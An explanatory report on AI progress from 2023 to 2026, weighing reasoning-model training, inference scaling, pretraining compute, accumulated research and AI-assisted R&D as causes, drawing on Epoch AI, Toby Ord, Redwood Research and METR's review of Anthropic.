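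Models from before 2024 could also write out their steps, but they gained little from writing at great length. Reinforcement learning trained them to use longer reasoning well, so its effect on ability is hard to separate from the effect of the extra computation. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two by comparing Claude 3.6 Sonnet with the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He plotted the newer model's scores against the length of its answers and fitted a line to estimate what it would have scored with answers as short as the older model's. He credited its gain over the older model at that length to reinforcement learning, and the rest of its gain to longer reasoning.

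| Benchmark | Total gain (percentage points) | At equal length | From longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers, so it cost about 30 times as much. Ord used data from Epoch AI, whose analysts Anson Ho and Arden Berg had compared the older model with the newer one when its reasoning was switched off. They estimated that about half of the gain came from training and half from reasoning. Ord objected that the newer model still wrote about twice as much in that mode, so part of the gain they had credited to training came from longer answers.

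Ord's method is an improvement, but it covers one pair of models and assumes that Anthropic built the newer one directly on the older. The split between gains from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning also depends on what one counts. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without reinforcement learning, so the gain from longer reasoning is partly due to that training too.

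Progress sped up around the time the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If models without reasoning would have kept improving at that rate, reasoning accounts for more than half of the yearly gain. But those models might have improved faster if companies had not moved people and chips to reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is imprecise or something else had begun to help.

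### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In the autumn of 2024, news reports said that AI companies were no longer gaining enough from larger pretraining runs to justify them. In January 2025, Caputo, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the pretraining approach "may be hitting a wall" just as governments were writing laws that assumed it would continue.

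GPT-4.5 came out the next month and seemed to confirm the reports. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* called it a research preview and highlighted its broader knowledge, more natural conversation and fewer false statements. The model was an attempt to scale pretraining by the old method. *GPT 4.5*, notes on an interview with the team that built the model, cites a convention at OpenAI that each whole number in a GPT name stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a step would be tenfold.

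If GPT-4.5 took about ten times GPT-4's compute, its loss was close to what the scaling laws predict. It was about 3 percent below GPT-4o's, and DeepMind's 2022 formula predicts that ten times the compute would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by about 4 percent. The comparison is rough, because the losses were measured on different kinds of text and GPT-4o already used better methods than GPT-4, but it shows no sign that the scaling law had failed. GPT-4.5 disappointed because training a smaller model to reason by then gave a larger gain for much less compute.

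OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented GPT-5 in August as a single system that switches automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5, the first such decrease in the GPT series. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the decision with rough numbers. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining compute as on post-training compute, for example $200 million and $2 million. The new methods could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, so $22 million could replace $202 million. Tripling the small post-training budget also improved performance at least as much as tripling the large pretraining budget.

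OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, practice tasks and compute for experiments, since every attempt at a problem takes more compute on a larger model. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

The press again reported a slowdown. Obsolete lists headlines from New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times, and argues that these articles compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old. GPT-4 had looked like a larger leap partly because people compared it with much older systems such as GPT-3, which had come out 34 months earlier. Epoch AI's index shows progress getting faster during these years, which supports Obsolete's argument over the headlines.

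### Text, chips or cheaper gains

Three explanations for the pause in pretraining were in circulation, and more than one may be right.

Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a full step beyond GPT-4, would need about 58 trillion tokens, more than four times what GPT-4 reportedly used. Good new text on that scale is hard to find, and Epoch AI acknowledged that the shortage might limit future runs. But Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.279 for the three Sonnet models to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, a 2026 model, and most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 FLOP. A company with better methods could therefore lower its loss substantially without a vast new supply of text.

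Chips were in short supply. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000, probably many more. He told Transformer that tying up around half of the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. To release a model 100 times larger than the last every two years, a company would have to increase its computing capacity tenfold each year.

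Labs may have put off scaling up pretraining because reasoning offered easier gains. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, said that pretraining was not dead, but that further gains from it would come after the easy gains from reasoning were used up. Grok 4 supports this explanation. xAI trained it on an exceptionally large scale, yet it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which suggests that its rivals' methods improved their models at least as much as the extra compute improved Grok 4.

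The last two explanations work best together. Chips were scarce, so companies used them where each one improved the model most, and for about two years that was in reasoning. Epoch AI expected this to end soon. By one estimate, companies were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would grow from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in eight months. After that, each further increase would take as much compute as scaling pretraining. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would again take more compute than GPT-4.5, and its later estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra suggests it was right.

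### Could the gains last?

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a company pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for reasoning on every question. Ord argues that this makes progress through longer reasoning much less sustainable than progress through pretraining. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, he warned that OpenAI's charts of o1's progress looked healthy only because each step along the horizontal axis multiplied the compute. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the one before.

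Ord thought reinforcement learning itself scaled even worse. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he compared two of OpenAI's charts for o1. Using 100 times as much reasoning at answer time raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. He calculated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. The early increases had added little to total training compute, since going from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute adds only 9 percent to the total. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

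Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes what Ord infers from rising costs. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models use more compute partly because they now do larger tasks, which would also take a person more work. It argues that the cost should be compared with that of paying a person to do the same work.

Redwood Research uses "inference scaling" only for cases where a model's spending on a task rises relative to what a person would cost. If one model spends $5 on a task that would cost $100 if a person did it, and its successor spends $40 on an $800 task, spending has grown eightfold but is still 5 percent of the human cost, so the next model can repeat the step. If the successor instead spends $400 on the $800 task, it costs half as much as a person, and another such step would make it more expensive than one. Redwood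 suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise in relative cost, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Ord accepts much of this test. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he reasons that if tasks get three times longer each year and the cost also triples, the model's cost relative to a person stays the same. He and Redwood Research disagree about which case describes the actual models, and neither had measured this well. Redwood Research illustrated its argument with invented data. Ord's Sonnet comparison used real data and tasks of fixed size, so the extra tokens were inference scaling by Redwood Research's definition. But 30 times as many tokens for a mathematics problem can still cost far less than a person's time, and falling prices offset much of the increase. At the prices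 Obsolete gives, an answer from GPT-5 with 30 times as many tokens as one from GPT-4 would cost less than three times as much.

Ord's evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that developers could not repeat the gain from the first step to reasoning models many times in the same way. He also suggested that companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, but they had not, since pretraining loss began to fall quickly again in 2026.

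### Does the period count for scale?

Judged by pretraining alone, the gains from 2023 to 2025 seem to come mainly from better methods. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. If reasoning training gives the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, growth accounting attributes the whole saving to better methods.

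But the new method could also be scaled up. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used over ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The step from o1 to o3 added 6.5 points to the index and looks much like the older kind of scaling, with more compute applied to a broadly similar method. The larger gain of 15.5 points, from GPT-4o to o1, depended on the new method, although o1 also used more compute in training and for every answer.

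Architecture seems to explain less of these gains. If o1 and o3 share GPT-4o's pretrained network, as their losses suggest, a new network design cannot explain why they outperform it. Changes to the Transformer, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention, helped indirectly by making long reasoning cheaper to run.

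## Why did pretraining improve faster in 2026?

After barely changing for almost three years, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026. OpenAI has not published the training compute behind each model, so outsiders cannot tell directly how much of the fall came from scale. The possible explanations are larger training runs on new data centres, several years of research reaching finished models at once, AI systems helping with the research, and a flaw in the measurement.

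### The break in OpenAI's curve

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's 13 published figures two days after they came out. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines, with a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest, unreleased model out of the fit.

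The later rate is more informative than the ratio, because the ratio depends heavily on GPT-3.5, the first point on the chart. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, which is as large as the whole fall along the first line. From GPT-4 to o3, two years later, it fell by only about 0.008. A fit starting at GPT-4 would therefore give an early slope near zero and a ratio much larger than seven. If the later rate continued, a developer at a loss of 0.76 would need five or six months to reach 0.68 to 0.70, the range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities.

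When compute grows by the same factor every year, a standard scaling law predicts that the loss will fall by less each year, because each year's growth removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above the floor. Suppose the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.5 and a model starts with a loss of 0.9. With compute growing 4.8-fold a year, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives falls of about 0.10, 0.07 and 0.06 in the first three years. To make the loss fall faster instead, a developer has to speed up the growth of compute, improve its methods, or both.

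Pretraining progress was also not steady before it sped up. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

| Model | Released | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.2 | late 2025 | close to GPT-4's |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5's |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 0.82 |
| The model that produced new mathematics | not stated | about 0.76 |

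OpenAI had therefore reached the loss of GPT-5.5 a year or more earlier, with a very large model that it chose not to build on. Part of the fall in loss in early 2026 brought its main line of models back to that level, while the fall from 0.876 to 0.76 was new progress.

According to METR's analysis, data on each model's training compute would help most in separating the effects of scale from those of method, and the same models' losses on ordinary prose would show whether the improvement extends beyond code.

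### Could the measurement be at fault?

Toby Ord, whose work on reasoning models suggested that their gains were hard to repeat, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how it was measured. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern in thezvi, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

A small test set makes each figure less certain, but it is unlikely to have caused the break. Every model predicts the same fixed text, so an unusual passage affects all of them. Random errors would also scatter the points above and below the old trend, but one model after another fell below it.

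The choice of text is a bigger concern. All the figures measure loss on OpenAI's own code, and companies have worked hard to make their models better at programming. Training on more or better code would lower a model's loss on this test even if the model predicted novels and news articles no better than before. A change in the training mix could therefore make the general progress of recent models look faster than it was.

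The tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the change cannot have caused a break in 2026. It may have hidden some improvement in earlier years, in which case the true acceleration was smaller than sevenfold.

Results from other companies suggest that the fall is real. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, which Microsoft described as in the same range as the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic measures loss on different text, and its curve also ends with a steep fall. According to 机器之心, the curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than the others and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's capability index. Because scores rose as loss fell, a quirk of OpenAI's code could explain part of the acceleration but probably not all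 of it.

### Larger runs on new data centres

Outsiders had reason to expect larger training runs in 2026. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that training compute would keep growing at its recent pace until 2026, when single companies would get one-gigawatt sites, such as the one Crusoe and Oracle were building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Companies also need hardware that can run large models for customers, and systems with enough memory to serve models of several trillion parameters at a reasonable price were scarce until late 2025. Memory capacity matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which can improve with more total parameters.

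Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used more than 40 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much that increase would lower the loss without better methods. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, as OpenAI's naming convention suggests, the increase lowered the loss by about 0.034. A fortyfold increase is about 1.6 tenfold increases, so at the same rate it would lower the loss by about 0.05. The loss actually fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, about three times as much.

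At that rate, OpenAI would have needed more than a thousand times GPT-4.5's compute to get from GPT-4.5's loss to 0.76 by compute alone, and no company had enough chips for such a run. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4.5's compute is not public and the change of tokenizer may hide part of GPT-4.5's gain. But larger runs could explain the whole fall only if correcting for these problems at least tripled the estimated effect of compute.

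In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had temporarily slowed scaling for safety reasons and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. That run cannot have caused the lower losses of models OpenAI had already trained by then.

### Years of research arriving together

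In a footnote to its post on perplexity, OpenAI attributes the acceleration "mostly to the outcomes of long term research and compute investments" and only in smaller part to automation. It does not say how much came from research and how much from compute.

This explanation is plausible because OpenAI probably used its better methods during the flat years to make models smaller rather than to lower their loss. Once a developer has enough chips to train a large model again, it can apply all those methods in one run, and several years of progress appear as a sudden drop in loss.

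At the earlier estimates of a threefold or sixfold gain a year from better methods, three years of research would multiply efficiency by 27 or 216. With 40 times the compute, effective compute would rise roughly 1,100-fold or 8,600-fold. At GPT-4.5's rate of 0.034 per tenfold increase in compute, the loss would fall by about 0.10 or 0.13.

| What changed after GPT-4 | Growth in effective compute | Predicted fall in loss |
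|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 40× | 0.05 |
| Compute, plus methods improving 3× a year | about 1,100× | 0.10 |
| Compute, plus methods improving 6× a year | about 8,600× | 0.13 |
| Actual fall, from 0.91 to 0.76 | | 0.15 |

Larger runs and stored-up research therefore account for two thirds or more of the fall in this calculation. That probably overstates their share, because GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4 and had better methods as well as more compute, so the tenfold increase in compute doesn't explain all of its gain. The calculation also assumes that new methods help equally at every scale. If some of them work best in very large runs, as the Transformer did, their benefit would have been hard to see until somebody trained a large model with them, and the delayed jump would be bigger.

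### Help from AI systems

OpenAI says its most recent models already contain "meaningful design contributions coming from AI," but it judges that automation was the smaller cause of the faster improvement. The company is in the best position to know, and the timing fits its judgment. A pretraining run takes months, and engineers settle most of its design beforehand, so the models released around the February 2026 breakpoint came mostly from decisions researchers made in 2025, when AI agents were much weaker.

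The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test of what AI agents could add to pretraining research. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs and had them start from a March 2026 record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small model quickly. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent.

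To compare these results with human work, METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that a person needs about 16 hours for each 1 percent of improvement. At $150 an hour, that costs about $2,500, so $10,000 would buy about 4 percent from a person. METR calls the budget at which people and agents give equal value the *expenditure horizon*, above which people give better value. It was between $0 and $3,300 for the six models. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could go into the project but found many of them unoriginal.

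Improvements are hard to find in a heavily optimised contest, and the estimate of human cost is very uncertain. METR (2026) also notes that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work, and that an agent could solve textbook problems well without being able to improve an algorithm that experts have already refined. It adds that controlled experiments on how much AI speeds up researchers are very difficult to run. Because of these weaknesses, AI help could be much larger or much smaller than the tests suggest.

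Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* summarises Thomas Kwa's argument that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents alone make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. But a researcher who writes code twice as fast may have to wait for chips to run experiments, so the company's pretraining methods won't necessarily improve twice as fast.

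### METR's review of Anthropic

METR had much closer access to research at Anthropic than outsiders have had at OpenAI. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to the German version on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They saw scores for unreleased models and internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, and held about 15 interviews.

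The main result is for finished models, not pretraining loss. Extracts in thezvi show that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled, though its staff would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute could still have been growing and contributing to progress. If it grew fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would have contributed equally to progress in both periods and could not explain why the second was faster.

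METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and development. Researchers told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, and it said the interviews and staff surveys were hard to interpret.

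METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but outsiders cannot check how it divided the credit because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish defending this on the grounds that publishing the causes "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. The removed evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR said that much of it allowed several plausible interpretations.

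Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR raised further doubts about its own finding. The speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. Anthropic may also have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster. METR's staff disagreed about some points.

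Two LessWrong commenters offered explanations that give AI assistance less credit. One of them, nostalgebraist, observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores had already started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were too weak at the time, so nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's could not be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

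This is a strong challenge, because METR's public evidence is mostly a change in the slope of benchmark scores, which reinforcement learning alone can cause. It also agrees with METR's own view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It explains 2026 as a whole less well, because Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell that year, and reinforcement learning does not lower that loss.

The other commenter, dprkay, redrew METR's chart without its trend lines. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the scores fit quite well with one jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest line of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay agreed that a jump alone could not explain METR's data. Mowshowitz similarly wrote in thezvi that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule that out.

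If dprkay is right, part of the apparent acceleration came from scaling up the model. That would be compatible with METR's finding on compute if Anthropic had been increasing its training compute at about the same rate all along and Mythos was the first model line to use it fully. Too few figures are public to tell whether that happened.

METR's conclusion that AI did most of the work at Anthropic is consistent with OpenAI's view that automation was a smaller cause of the fall in OpenAI's loss, because the two claims describe different measures in different periods. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in February 2026, long after its scores had sped up. Anthropic's scores sped up in October 2025, and its steepest published fall in loss came a year later.

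### How methods can dominate while compute stays essential

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because companies need compute to make algorithmic progress.

Suppose that over two years a company doubles the compute of its final training run while its methods become six times as efficient each year. Effective compute rises 72-fold, by a factor of 2 from compute and 36 from methods. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 16 percent of the gain. This example seems to fit Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 FLOP. But if the company had only a tenth of its chips for the final run, its model would still be weaker by roughly eight months of progress on the benchmark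 scale that Ho and colleagues used. Compute's share of the gain is small because compute grew little, but the model's capability still depends on it.

With fewer chips for experiments, the company would also have found fewer of those methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence. It measures AI progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. In the model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. Slower growth in compute would therefore slow growth in the time horizon, even if better algorithms had directly caused most of the earlier gains.

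METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't fit easily with the simplest version of that model, because capabilities improved faster while training compute did not grow faster. Anthropic may have expanded its experiment compute faster, which METR lists separately from training compute, or AI assistance may have let researchers get more out of each experiment. One METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted in thezvi, said that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

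If AI assistance keeps raising the value of each experiment, chips may limit progress less than they have so far. METR saw no significant evidence that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or new algorithms would stop Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review as Anthropic supplied more detail.
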